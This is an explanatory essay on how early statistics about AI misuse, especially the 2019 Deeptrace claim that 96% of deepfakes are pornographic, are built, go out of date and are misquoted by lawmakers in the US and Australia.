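# How early statistics on AI misuse go out of date and mislead policy

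## What a misuse statistic counts and why it goes out of date

A misuse statistic is a number that people cite to show how often an AI capability is used to cause harm, how much harm results, or who is responsible. Examples include the number of deepfakes online and the share of frauds that involve a cloned voice. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The first such statistic tends to appear soon after the capability does, when few people are looking for misuse and nobody has settled how to count it. Legislators, journalists and campaigners may then quote it for years. Low estimates of misuse go out of date just as high ones do, and the harm may be serious even when the figure is badly made.

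For example, in 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer fraud, was still quoting research which found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles consumer complaints). The surveys behind that percentage date from 2005 to 2017, before the generative AI tools that fraudsters now use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used the percentage because it was available, to estimate the number of victims of investment scams that use deepfakes. At that rate there are about 20 victims for every complaint, so some 62,000 complaints in 2025 about one type of cryptocurrency fraud became about 1.24 million victims. They mark the estimate as low-confidence, and add that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved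 a deepfake. The estimate also depends heavily on the old percentage. If 10% of victims complain today, the same complaints imply 620,000 victims, and if 2.4% do, about 2.6 million.

### Counts, shares, rates and prevalence

A count is a total. A share is a count divided by a larger total (the denominator) that includes it. A rate divides a count by some measure of opportunity, such as miles driven or messages sent. Mixing up a count and a rate can reverse a conclusion. US regulators received 537 reports of crashes involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, nearly twice as many. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. An emergency department needs the count, but anyone asking whether the vehicles are getting safer needs the rate.

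The rate for deliberate misuse usually can't be calculated, because attackers do not declare their attempts and few people report the ones that fail. The same researchers tried to work out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and deepfake investment scams were becoming more harmful per attempt, but had to leave both unclassified.

Prevalence is the share of a defined population (posts, users, conversations) that a problem affects in a stated period. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure measures distress, not misuse, but it specifies a population, a period and a condition, which readers need in order to compare it with other percentages.

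Incidents are easy to confuse with reports, the individual notices or articles about them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,114 reports of 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms that volunteers build mostly from news stories. That database had already grouped the articles by incident, but other collections group them less well. Mengesha and colleagues searched a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, for cases in 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries and were left with three individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles about the trend.

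Counting entries can also understate the number of events. The same search of the AI Incident Database produced only 12 entries for 2025, but a couple of these summarised whole platforms, and the estimated number of harmful conversations behind the 12 was between 10,014 and 110,025. An entry may therefore represent a fraction of an event or thousands of events. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on 9,705 news articles from three collections without removing the overlaps between them. This is reasonable for sorting the ways in which people respond to AI failures, which is the paper's purpose, but it would be a serious mistake in a count of failures.

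### Where people looked, and how hard

Every count comes from a sampling frame, the list of places, people or records from which the counter draws. The frame is often much narrower than the claims people later base on the count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children, all from three collections that depend mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory sources. It warns against treating the figures as global, and notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report. News coverage also favours well-known companies, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own data.

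Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check news-based counts against mandatory reports. California requires every company testing these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the news-based AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded between zero and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation. At that level, one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for late news coverage barely raised the correlation. The monthly numbers are small, and crashes are not misuse. But crashes happen on public streets, while most people who misuse AI try to hide it, so there is little reason to expect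 news-based counts to track misuse more closely.

Detection effort, or how hard someone looks for misuse, can change a count while misuse stays the same. This is a particular problem in figures that AI companies publish about their own enforcement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, compares OpenAI's moderation figures with the use of its chatbot. Between 2024 and 2025, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1 times and daily messages 5.8 times. More use, more abuse and better detection could each have contributed to the rise in actions and reports, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. Trout and colleagues also had to leave out one bulk action from 2024, in which OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared chats discoverable and removed the links. Including it would have made misuse in 2024 look much higher,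 because this policy change would have made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

False positives, cases that a person or program wrongly marks as misuse, inflate a count, whereas missed cases lower it. When misuse is rare, false positives can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a platform holds a million images, of which 1,000 are abusive deepfakes. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. Anyone who published the number of flags as the number of deepfakes would overstate it almost elevenfold, even though the detector classifies about 99% of the images correctly. Analysts can correct for this if somebody has measured the detector's error rates.

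### The recording identity

Leaving false positives aside, a simple identity connects the record with what happened:

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that someone notices × chance that whoever notices reports it

If 10,000 cases of misuse occur in a year, and people notice 10% of them and report 20% of those they notice, the record holds 200 cases, or 2% of the total. If a new law then requires platforms to report misuse and moderators get better tools, people might notice 25% of cases and report 40% of those. The record would rise to 1,000 cases, or 10% of the total, even though misuse had not changed. If misuse had halved, the record would still hold 500 cases, two and a half times as many as before.

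Real records pass through more than two filters. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a case enters a public incident database only if someone detects the harm, attributes it to AI, records it and passes the record on, and the people who run the database then pick it up and judge it to be within scope. If half of all cases survived each of those six stages, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

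An analyst also cannot recover the missing factor from the count itself. Cook (2010), in *Estimating reporting rates*, considers two towns with the same expected number of reported burglaries. One has many burglaries, which people seldom report, and the other has few, which people usually report. In theory, the variation from year to year could distinguish them. If r is the expected number of reports and p is the chance that a burglary leads to one, the variance is r(1 − p), so the counts vary slightly more in the town with less reporting. But with 200 expected reports, the standard deviation is 14.0 when p is 2% and 13.4 when p is 10%, and a few years of data could not reveal so small a difference. The analyst has to estimate p from another source, such as a survey of victims or the overlap between independently compiled lists.

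Police figures for England and Wales are a well-documented example of the identity. In 2014 inspectors found that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes people reported to them, and the figures lost their official accreditation, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*. Forces then got better at recording. Sky News' *Knife crime in England and Wales drops by 10%, data shows* (2026) reports that recorded offences excluding fraud and computer misuse rose from 3.9 million in 2015/16 to 5.24 million in 2025, and that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) attributes the increases largely to improved recording. Going from 81% to perfect recording would add roughly 23%, and the total rose by 34%, so better recording could explain much of the increase but not all of it. Categories within the total can also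 move in opposite directions. ONS reports that in the year to December 2025, robberies of personal property fell by 12% while robbery overall rose by 4%, mainly because police were recording more of the robberies that businesses suffer.

ONS prefers its household survey for long-term trends in the crimes the survey covers. The survey asks people what has happened to them, whether or not they told the police. Few kinds of AI misuse have anything comparable.

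### How fast a figure ages

Even a perfect count describes only the time at which someone made it. If the true number doubles every d months, then after t months an old count is too low by a factor of 2^(t/d). The factors grow quickly:

| True number doubles every | Count is 1 year old | 2 years old | 5 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 2 | 5.7 |

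Growth doesn't keep doubling forever, so the 1,024 in the right-hand column can't be used to turn a five-year-old count into a current estimate. The formula does give a period of validity, the time for which a figure stays accurate enough for the decision it supports. If a decision can tolerate an error of a factor of k, the count is valid for d × log₂(k) months. A number that doubles every year stays within a factor of two for twelve months, but within a factor of 1.5 for only seven. Insurers face the same problem because they set prices from past losses. Trout and colleagues expect loss data on AI agents to age too fast for the usual methods, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. Nobody has shown that misuse grows at that rate, but if it did, a year-old count would be too low by a factor of eight.

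Shares behave differently. Let s be the share of the counted category at the start, and suppose that everything else grows g times as much as that category does. The new share is

s / (s + (1 − s)g)

The category's own growth cancels out because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. If all deepfakes increase sixteenfold and the mix stays the same, an old count is wrong by a factor of 16, but an old share is still right. If the counted category grows fourfold and the rest sixteenfold, g is 4. The old count is then wrong by a factor of four, and a 90% share falls to 69%. A 90% share falls to 50% when g is 9, and a 96% share does so when g is 24. People have cited 96% since 2019 as the share of deepfakes that are pornographic.

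Counts therefore usually go out of date faster than shares, but small shares can be an exception. If a category makes up 1% of the total and grows tenfold while the rest stays the same, its share rises to 9.2%, and the old percentage is almost as wrong as the old count. A large share can mislead even when it stays accurate, because it can still be 90% after the number of victims has multiplied by sixteen.

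Figures also go out of date for reasons other than smooth growth. The tools change. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed close to zero until the end of 2022 and surged in 2023, so a careful count from 2021 would have described a technology that few people could use well. The users change too. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, and the later users may misuse it at different rates and in different ways than the early ones did. Definitions of misuse also change when a legislature creates an offence or a company rewrites its rules.

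Sometimes the data source behind a statistic changes or disappears. The telecoms company Verizon compiles a yearly report on data breaches from information sent in by contributors, who vary between editions. Between two successive editions, breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and the change of contributors. Police use of facial recognition in US cities was harder for them to estimate because the public data stop in 2020, when police in 20% of the sampled cities used it. They estimate that the figure for 2025 is 32%, with a plausible range from 25% to 56%.

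### Mutant statistics

A figure can also become wrong because somebody rewords it, even if nothing in the world has changed. The sociologist Joel Best calls such figures "mutant statistics". *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics* (Best, 2001) traces one to the Children's Defense Fund, an advocacy group, which wrote in 1994 that the number of American children killed each year by guns had doubled since 1950. A journal article changed this to a doubling every year since 1950, and a graduate student copied the sentence into a dissertation proposal with a footnote. If one child had been killed in 1950, the new version would imply 35 trillion deaths in 1995. The article's author, the journal's editor and the student never did the multiplication. The original claim was also weaker than it sounded, because the US population grew by about 73% over the same period, so deaths per head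 rose by only about 16%.

Best separates figures that mutate from figures that are "born bad" because they rest on guesses or doubtful data. A statistic can be both, and it can mutate even when the number hardly changes. MathBlog's *Damned Lies and Statistics*, a review of the book that Best's essay comes from, describes how American activists took a figure of about 800,000 reports of missing children, most of them short absences by teenagers, and rounded it up to a million. They then quoted it in contexts that suggested abduction and murder by strangers.

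When claims about AI misuse are repeated, the source's apparent standing can change along with the wording. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues, one of whom works for the organisation behind the database, see the episode as a sign of how much the public wants such statements and how carefully they need to be made.

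### Who counts first, and why lawmakers use the result

The first count of a new kind of misuse often comes from a company that sells protection against it, because such a company already scans its customers' calls, files or identity checks. It therefore has data before any ministry or university has designed a survey, and it can publish a total at little extra cost. These figures are called vendor telemetry. They cover customers who bought the product, often because they were already under attack, and the company gains when readers find the threat alarming. Growth percentages can sound alarming without showing how many attempts there were, since a rise of 900% may mean that attempts went from 2 to 20 or from 20,000 to 200,000.

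Surveys have their own problems, as earlier research on cybercrime found. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research report that most estimates of losses draw the bulk of their total from a minority of very high, unverified answers, in some cases just one or two. For example, if 2,000 respondents represent 250 million adults, each represents 125,000 people, and one respondent who claims to have lost $20,000 adds $2.5 billion to the national total.

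Others besides vendors have an interest in misuse figures. Campaigners want attention for a harm, politicians want support for a bill, and newspapers want a striking line. AI developers and the businesses that use their products have reason to keep numbers low or to publish none, and Trout and colleagues note that concern for reputation discourages firms from disclosing AI failures. A figure from an interested source can still be true. Best argues against cynicism, since every statistic has flaws and the useful question is whether they make it unfit for the purpose at hand.

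Lawmakers face what the International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed in 2026, calls the "evidence dilemma", as One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains. The report warns, in a passage quoted in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Official data will not resolve this soon. When Mengesha and colleagues surveyed the law in May 2026, the European Union required companies to report serious AI incidents to the authorities, but did not require anyone to consolidate or publish the reports. California's law covered only a handful of leading developers and the gravest events, and New York's similar law was not due to take effect until 2027.

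So a legislator who wants a number in the first years of a new capability will often find a figure from a vendor or campaigner, or a tally of news stories. Whether such a number is good enough depends on the decision. A count of confirmed cases, with duplicates removed, establishes a minimum that stays valid even if misuse grows, and that may be enough to justify making an act a crime. Deciding how many investigators to hire requires a dated estimate of the total.

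## The 2019 survey behind "96% of deepfakes are pornography"

The claim that 96% of deepfakes are pornography comes from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company, later renamed Sensity, that developed software for detecting deepfakes. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and classed 96% of them as pornographic. Patrini, the company's founder, describes this in the foreword as a share of all deepfake videos online, but according to the appendix, the team counted only the videos it found on particular sites with particular search terms.

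### What Deeptrace searched

The team collected its data in June and July 2019, entirely from English-language sources, and treated each kind of site differently.

The researchers searched for "deepfake" on the ten mainstream pornography sites with the most traffic, using each site's own search box, and recorded the number of results. One site had disabled searches for the word, so they looked through it by hand. Eight of the ten sites hosted deepfakes, 802 videos in all.

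They also found nine sites dedicated to deepfake pornography, through Google searches for phrases such as "deepfake porn website" and through links on deepfake forums. They counted all 13,254 videos on these sites. Two of the sites had some videos that might have been made with ordinary editing software instead of AI. The team included these videos because the sites didn't explain how their videos were made and one kept part of its content behind a paywall.

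Other deepfakes came from YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion. Searching YouTube for "deepfake" returned both deepfakes and videos that just discussed them, so the team counted only channels that published entirely or mostly deepfakes. They searched the three smaller hosts by keyword and checked each video by hand. They skipped Reddit because almost all the deepfakes posted there were hosted on YouTube.

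The two pornographic totals add up to 14,056, or 95.8% of the 14,678 videos, which leaves 622 that were not pornographic. The 96% figure largely reflects the nine dedicated sites, which supplied 90% of all the videos counted. Without them, the pornographic share would have been 802 out of 1,424, or 56%.

### How the search shaped the share

The team counted whole sites for pornographic deepfakes but only selected YouTube channels for non-pornographic ones. The count would have missed a single face-swapped sketch that a comedian posted among a hundred ordinary ones. The YouTube rule was sensible, but it probably made the search more complete for pornography than for other deepfakes.

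The effect depends on how much more complete it was. Suppose the team found a fraction a of all pornographic deepfake videos and a fraction b of all the others. The true share is then

14,056 / (14,056 + 622 × a/b)

so missing half of everything would do no harm, and only the ratio of a to b matters:

| Pornographic videos were this many times as likely to be found (a/b) | True pornographic share |
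|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.8% |
| 1 | 95.8% |
| 2 | 91.9% |
| 5 | 81.9% |
| 10 | 69.3% |
| 23 | about 50% |

Nobody has measured how much better the team was at finding pornographic deepfakes than other kinds. It could have been worse at finding them, since people share many sexual deepfakes privately. The claim that most deepfake videos were pornography would hold unless the team was about 23 times better at finding pornography than at finding the rest. But the 96% figure is right only if the search covered both kinds equally well.

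The survey counted videos, so it also left out sound recordings and almost all still images. Yet Ajder and colleagues describe DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes and went on sale on 23 June 2019, in the middle of their data collection. Its sellers reported 95,464 active users that month. If each had made one picture, the app alone would have produced more than six times as many deepfakes as the survey counted. Including these pictures would have raised the pornographic share, while including cloned voices would have lowered it. The same report describes a British energy firm that lost $243,000 to a caller who allegedly used a synthetic copy of an executive's voice.

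The team could not search private messages. Ajder also told IEEE Spectrum, in *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, that the team had largely skipped the dark web and had not gone far beyond the English-speaking internet. Even so, South Korean singers made up a quarter of the people shown on the pornographic sites.

The most important omission was videos that nobody had labelled as deepfakes. Sites that sell fake celebrity pornography advertise it as fake because that is what their visitors are looking for, so a search for the word "deepfake" finds it easily. Someone who forges a video to swing an election or defraud a bank hides the fact that it is fake, so the same search will find it only after somebody has exposed it.

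### Who appeared in the videos

The finding that deepfake pornography exclusively targets women comes from a smaller sample. Patrini told VICE that the company had examined 7,144 videos from five of the dedicated sites and fewer than 500 from 14 YouTube channels. Everyone shown on the pornographic sites was a woman, whereas 61% of the people on the YouTube channels were men. About 99% of the women worked in entertainment.

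That last percentage partly reflects the method. The team took names from the video titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's sex, nationality and profession. Wikidata covers well-known people, such as actresses, and would almost certainly have no entry for somebody's former girlfriend.

The sample can also help estimate how much the two doubtful sites affected the survey's figures. The team excluded them and chose the five largest remaining sites. If the 7,144 videos were everything on those five, the other four sites held the remaining 6,110. Two of these four were smaller than any of the five, so together they held at most about 2,860. The two doubtful sites therefore held at least 3,250 videos, more than a fifth of the whole survey. Only some of those videos were suspect, but removing both sites completely would cut the total to between about 8,600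 and 11,400. The better-known figure, the pornographic share, would fall only to between 93% and 95%.

### Two incompatible totals from 2023

Four years later the website Home Security Heroes, also known as Security Hero, published its own *State of Deepfakes*. Hurst reported in *Generative AI fueling spread of deepfake pornography across the internet* that the site's analysts had studied 95,820 videos, 85 channels and more than 100 websites, and had found that 98% of the videos were pornographic. FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish fact-checking organisation, quotes a description of the method from the report that gives only those three totals, without search terms, collection dates or a rule for choosing the channels. FactCheckNI adds that both companies looked for deepfake forums and websites and checked some of the most popular pornography sites, so the new survey probably had the same bias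 as the 2019 one.

Security Hero also announced a 550% increase since 2019, which comes from comparing its count of 95,820 with Deeptrace's 14,678. Deepfakes certainly became more common in those years, but Security Hero's analysts may also have searched more places than Deeptrace did, and nobody can separate the two effects without knowing where they searched.

WIRED's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reported a much larger total the same year. An independent researcher, who asked for anonymity for fear of being targeted, found at least 244,625 videos uploaded to the 35 leading websites that hosted deepfake pornography, either exclusively or alongside other material. The total excluded social media, private sharing, manipulated photographs and 300 general pornography sites that the researcher had also identified.

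One count of deepfake pornography on 35 sites was two and a half times Security Hero's figure for all deepfake videos on the internet. Different dates and deleted videos can't easily explain the gap. According to WIRED, the two largest sites held 44,000 videos each and five others held more than 10,000 each, so seven sites alone had more than 138,000. Security Hero's 95,820 may be a reasonable count of the videos its analysts studied, but it can't have been the total number online.

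The WIRED analysis also shows how quickly such totals went out of date. People uploaded about 59,000 videos to the 35 sites in all the years before 2022, 73,000 in 2022, and 113,000 in the first nine months of 2023. WIRED called the last change a 54% increase, but that compares nine months with twelve. At the same monthly pace, the 2023 total would have reached about 151,000, more than double the 2022 total.

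### A full count of one site

Because WIRED named neither the researcher nor the sites, outsiders could not repeat the analysis. Han, Li and colleagues, a university team, provided a partial check in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), a study of what was then the largest open community for sexual deepfakes. In October and November 2023, their software went through every page of the site's video listings and found 42,986 videos, posted by 1,880 users. That is close to the 44,000 that WIRED gave for each of the two largest sites, and nearly three times the total Deeptrace found across all the sites it searched in 2019.

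Han and colleagues also checked Deeptrace's picture of the victims. They used search engines, news stories and social media profiles to research the 1,942 people who appeared most often. Women made up 95.3% of them. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, which on Instagram meant people with at least 100,000 followers. Yet 271 people, or 14%, fell far short of the rules, and the researchers could find no trace online of 29 of these. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders who had little or no following. The proportion of ordinary people across the whole site was probably higher, since the team examined only the half of its targets who were depicted most often. However, some people may have deleted their accounts after being targeted. The site may also have changed since 2019, but the contrast with Deeptrace's 99% suggests that a lookup in a database of famous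 people can miss ordinary victims.

A study of one pornographic site can't show what share of all deepfakes are pornographic, so Han and colleagues repeat the 98% figure from industry reports.

### Different places, different mixes

Researchers who use sources other than pornography sites find a very different mix of synthetic media. For *The spread of synthetic media on X*, Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) used Community Notes, which let users of X (formerly Twitter) add corrections and context to posts. They searched the notes from December 2022 to September 2023 for terms such as "deepfake" and "AI-generated media", examined the 682 posts they found, and kept 566 according to their methods section, or 556 according to their summary. Most of the posts (59.3%) were not political, and 76.4% contained images instead of video. The most viewed included a picture of Elon Musk and an imaginary Netflix-themed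 restaurant.

Synthetic media is a broader category than deepfakes because it includes images of things, such as restaurants, as well as impersonations of people. Another 89 posts had disappeared before Corsi and colleagues could look at them. The researchers recorded only whether a post was political and whether it held an image or a video, so their data contain no figure for pornography. Their sample would have missed most of it anyway, because users write notes about posts that might mislead someone, and viewers don't need a note to know that a video on an account full of celebrity fakes is fake. The study therefore found posts that looked real enough for somebody to object, whereas Deeptrace mostly found videos whose makers advertised them as fake.

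The share of deepfakes that are sexual depends as much on whether one counts items or views as on where one looks. The few hundred posts on X had more than 1.5 billion views, roughly 2.7 million each. The 42,986 videos on MrDeepFakes also had more than 1.5 billion, roughly 35,000 each. In the two collections combined, sexual deepfakes make up almost 99% of items but about half of views. Views on the two sites are not equivalent, because a post on X can get one when a user scrolls past it, but neither way of counting is obviously the right one.

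Surveys of the public produce a different mix. Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Deepfake*, asked 1,403 British adults which kinds of deepfake they had seen. Of these, 50.2% said they had seen deepfakes of entertainers or other celebrities, 34.1% of politicians, and 18.8% deepfake pornography. The categories overlap, and memory is unreliable, since an average of 3.5% of respondents said they had seen political deepfakes that the researchers had made up. The survey is still better evidence of what the public encounters than Deeptrace's count, which says more about what was on websites. Neither estimates the share of all deepfakes that are pornographic. Sippy and colleagues note that there was little recent evidence on how common deepfakes are, and they use the 96% figure in their own introduction.

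### Research since 2025

Researchers have since studied sites, tools and victims more closely, but the work published in 2025 and 2026 does not repeat Deeptrace's survey. The nearest equivalent counts websites. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale, who checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026. They found 88 sites that hosted sexual deepfakes made without consent, including 38 dedicated to them. The team collected the addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026). Deeptrace found nine dedicated sites in 2019, also mainly through Google, so the number has probably grown. But counting sites doesn't measure how many videos they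 hold, or how many deepfakes of other kinds exist elsewhere.

Repeating the 2019 search would now be less informative because the places where people share deepfakes have changed. MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites before and after the closure and used each site's other pornographic sections to predict what would have happened had MrDeepFakes stayed open. One forum's deepfake section gained an average of 737 more posts a week than predicted, although the rise began before the closure. They also read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from a request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum. About 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of people who seemed to be private individuals, such as the posters' wives, colleagues and classmates. Few of these pictures would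 turn up in a search of celebrity sites. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, likewise describes an activity that became harder to see after several large public collections went offline.

Much of the abuse now also consists of still images that users make themselves. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into fake nudes, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 AI models for generating images of particular people. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times. Of the more than 2,000 models analysed in detail, 96% targeted women. Readers could easily mistake this for confirmation of Deeptrace's 96%, which is the share of deepfakes that are pornographic.

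Counts based on news reports have a different weakness, which is that one tool can dominate them. Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, collected 821 publicly reported deepfake attacks from the first half of 2026, involving about 3.46 million files. The chatbot Grok accounted for 87% of the files that the company could count and trace to a tool, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*. Any breakdown of those files by type would therefore mostly describe what people did with Grok.

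Shultz avoids the problem of an unknown total by auditing a known group, the 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union. The audit found sexual deepfakes depicting or associated with 138 women and nine men, or about one in 14 of the women members and one in 500 of the men. The search will have missed some cases, and parliamentarians are far more visible than most people. But because the population and date are known, another researcher can repeat the audit and see whether the shares have changed.

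The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributed the 96% figure to "a 2019 study". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) drops the date and introduces the figure with "Studies show", in the present tense, which suggests that the mix of deepfakes has not changed since 2019.

### The case for the survey

The survey was a useful correction in 2019. Journalists and politicians were worrying mainly about forged videos in elections, and committees of the US Congress had discussed whether such videos would undermine democracy. Deeptrace showed that people were already using the technology on a large scale, and using it against women. The company also had little obvious reason to exaggerate this finding, since it hoped to sell its detection tools to news organisations and online platforms, which were more worried about political forgeries.

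Outside experts welcomed the work at the time. Farid, who would help count the abuse sites in 2026, told IEEE Spectrum that there was "a lot of value" in trying to understand the landscape. Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, who also study faked media, thought the report was a good start but wanted a university to lead the next count and submit it to peer review. Unlike many companies, Ajder and colleagues had made that easier by publishing their search terms and admitting their doubts about two of the sites.

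The survey's central finding has held up for the sites it covered. In mid-2019 nearly all the openly labelled deepfake videos there were sexual, and every pornographic video in the sample showed a woman. The later counts of MrDeepFakes and of the 35 leading sites show that the abuse then grew enormously. Legislators had good evidence that sexual deepfakes deserved a law of their own, even if the true share was 70% rather than 96%.

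The survey is much weaker evidence that other deepfakes hardly matter, though a reader might infer this from the remaining 4%. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019), a news story about the same report, opened with the political crises the report described. In Gabon, soldiers who attempted a coup in January 2019 cited the president's odd appearance in a New Year's video, which a Gabonese politician and many social media users had called a deepfake. Forensic analysts later found no sign of manipulation, so even a perfect count of deepfakes would have left the episode out.

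## How the deepfake pornography figures reached lawmakers between 2019 and 2026

Politicians in the United States, Australia and Northern Ireland have quoted Deeptrace's 96% or Security Hero's later figures when calling for action against sexual deepfakes. Some presented a share of videos as a share of all AI-made images, or a rise over four years as a yearly rise. These mistakes probably had little effect on whether the bills passed, because the case for the bills rested on harm to victims.

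### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act is a US bill that would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes, shares or solicits sexual deepfakes of them without their consent. Senators Durbin and Graham, who led the bill, wrote in their summary, *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, that "a 2019 study" had found 96% of deepfake videos to be nonconsensual pornography. They left out the limits of the study's search, but readers could see from the date that the figure was about five years old.

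Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the DEFIANCE Act on 7 March 2024. In her office's press release, *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (2024), she gave the figure in the present tense, with no date or source: "96% of deepfake videos circulating online are nonconsensual pornography". The news site Common Dreams credited the figure to a 2019 study by DeepTrace Labs. But when the Senate passed a new version of the bill in January 2026, Richman (2026), in *Senate Passes Bill Allowing Victims to Sue Over Deepfake Porn Videos*, repeated Ocasio-Cortez's statement without mentioning that it was almost two years old or that the percentage came from the summer of 2019.

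Ocasio-Cortez also applied the percentage to more and more material. In September 2024, she applied "over 90%" to all deepfake videos *made*, including any that were never posted, according to another release from her office, *Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, DWC Policy Co-Chair Ayanna Pressley* (2024). In January 2026, she applied it to "all deepfake images that AI has generated", as *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026) records, and the Riverfront Times repeated the claim. Deeptrace had left out almost all still images, so its survey can't support a statement about them. She made the broadest claim in a YouTube video that NewsTalk 98.7 covered in *AOC touts bill to fight AI deepfake pornography*, saying that 90% to 95% of "all the images and video that AI has generated" was deepfake pornography. She may have meant only deepfakes, but her words also cover every other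 kind of AI-generated image and video.

For the videos Deeptrace set out to count, "over 90%" is still a safer claim than 96%. The share stays above 90% unless the team was more than 2.5 times as likely to find a pornographic deepfake as another kind.

Other supporters used newer numbers. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association, an advocacy group that helped draft the bill, states on its website that "over 98%" of deepfakes online are explicit. Security Hero's figure was 98%, and it covered only videos. Durbin's office told reporters in January 2026 that the number of pornographic deepfake videos online had increased ninefold since 2019. A ninefold increase from Deeptrace's count of 14,056 would be about 127,000, which matches neither Security Hero's 95,820 nor the 244,625 that WIRED reported. Richman's article gives no source for the claim.

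None of these percentages is in the version of the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* that the Senate passed on 13 January 2026. It opens with nine findings about the technology and the harm it does to victims, such as depression, fear of being in public and trouble at work. The closest thing to a statistic is the statement that "hundreds of apps" can quickly make these fakes. The House had still not voted when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for the bill, as CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Hilton said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. That would be more than the number of deepfake videos that Security Hero reported for the whole internet in 2023, although her total may include still images.

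### From 550% in four years to 550% a year

In Australia, the head of the online safety regulator, Julie Inman Grant, described a four-year increase in deepfakes as a yearly one. On 23 July 2024, a Senate committee held a hearing on a bill to create new offences for sharing sexual material, including deepfakes, without consent. The regulator's written submission of the same date (eSafety, 2024) correctly cited a study that found a 550% increase in deepfake videos between 2019 and 2023. But Inman Grant told the committee that explicit deepfakes had increased "as much as 550 per cent year on year since 2019", according to eSafety's *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement*.

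A 550% increase multiplies a number by 6.5. Applying it once to Deeptrace's 14,678 videos gives about 95,400, close to Security Hero's total of 95,820. If the number had grown by 550% every year for four years, it would have reached 26.2 million (14,678 × 6.5⁴), or 273 times Security Hero's total. Growth from Deeptrace's figure to Security Hero's over four years averages about 60% a year.

The claim is wrong even with the words "as much as". If deepfakes had increased by 550% in even one of those years, Security Hero's total would mean there was no net growth over the other three. The true rate may well have been higher than 60% in some years. In WIRED's data, the number of videos ever uploaded to the 35 sites more than doubled in 2022, then rose by 86% in the first nine months of 2023. Both increases are still far below 550% a year.

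Inman Grant also changed "deepfake videos" to "explicit deepfakes". This made little difference because both surveys classed nearly all the videos as pornographic, and the increase for those alone was about 568%.

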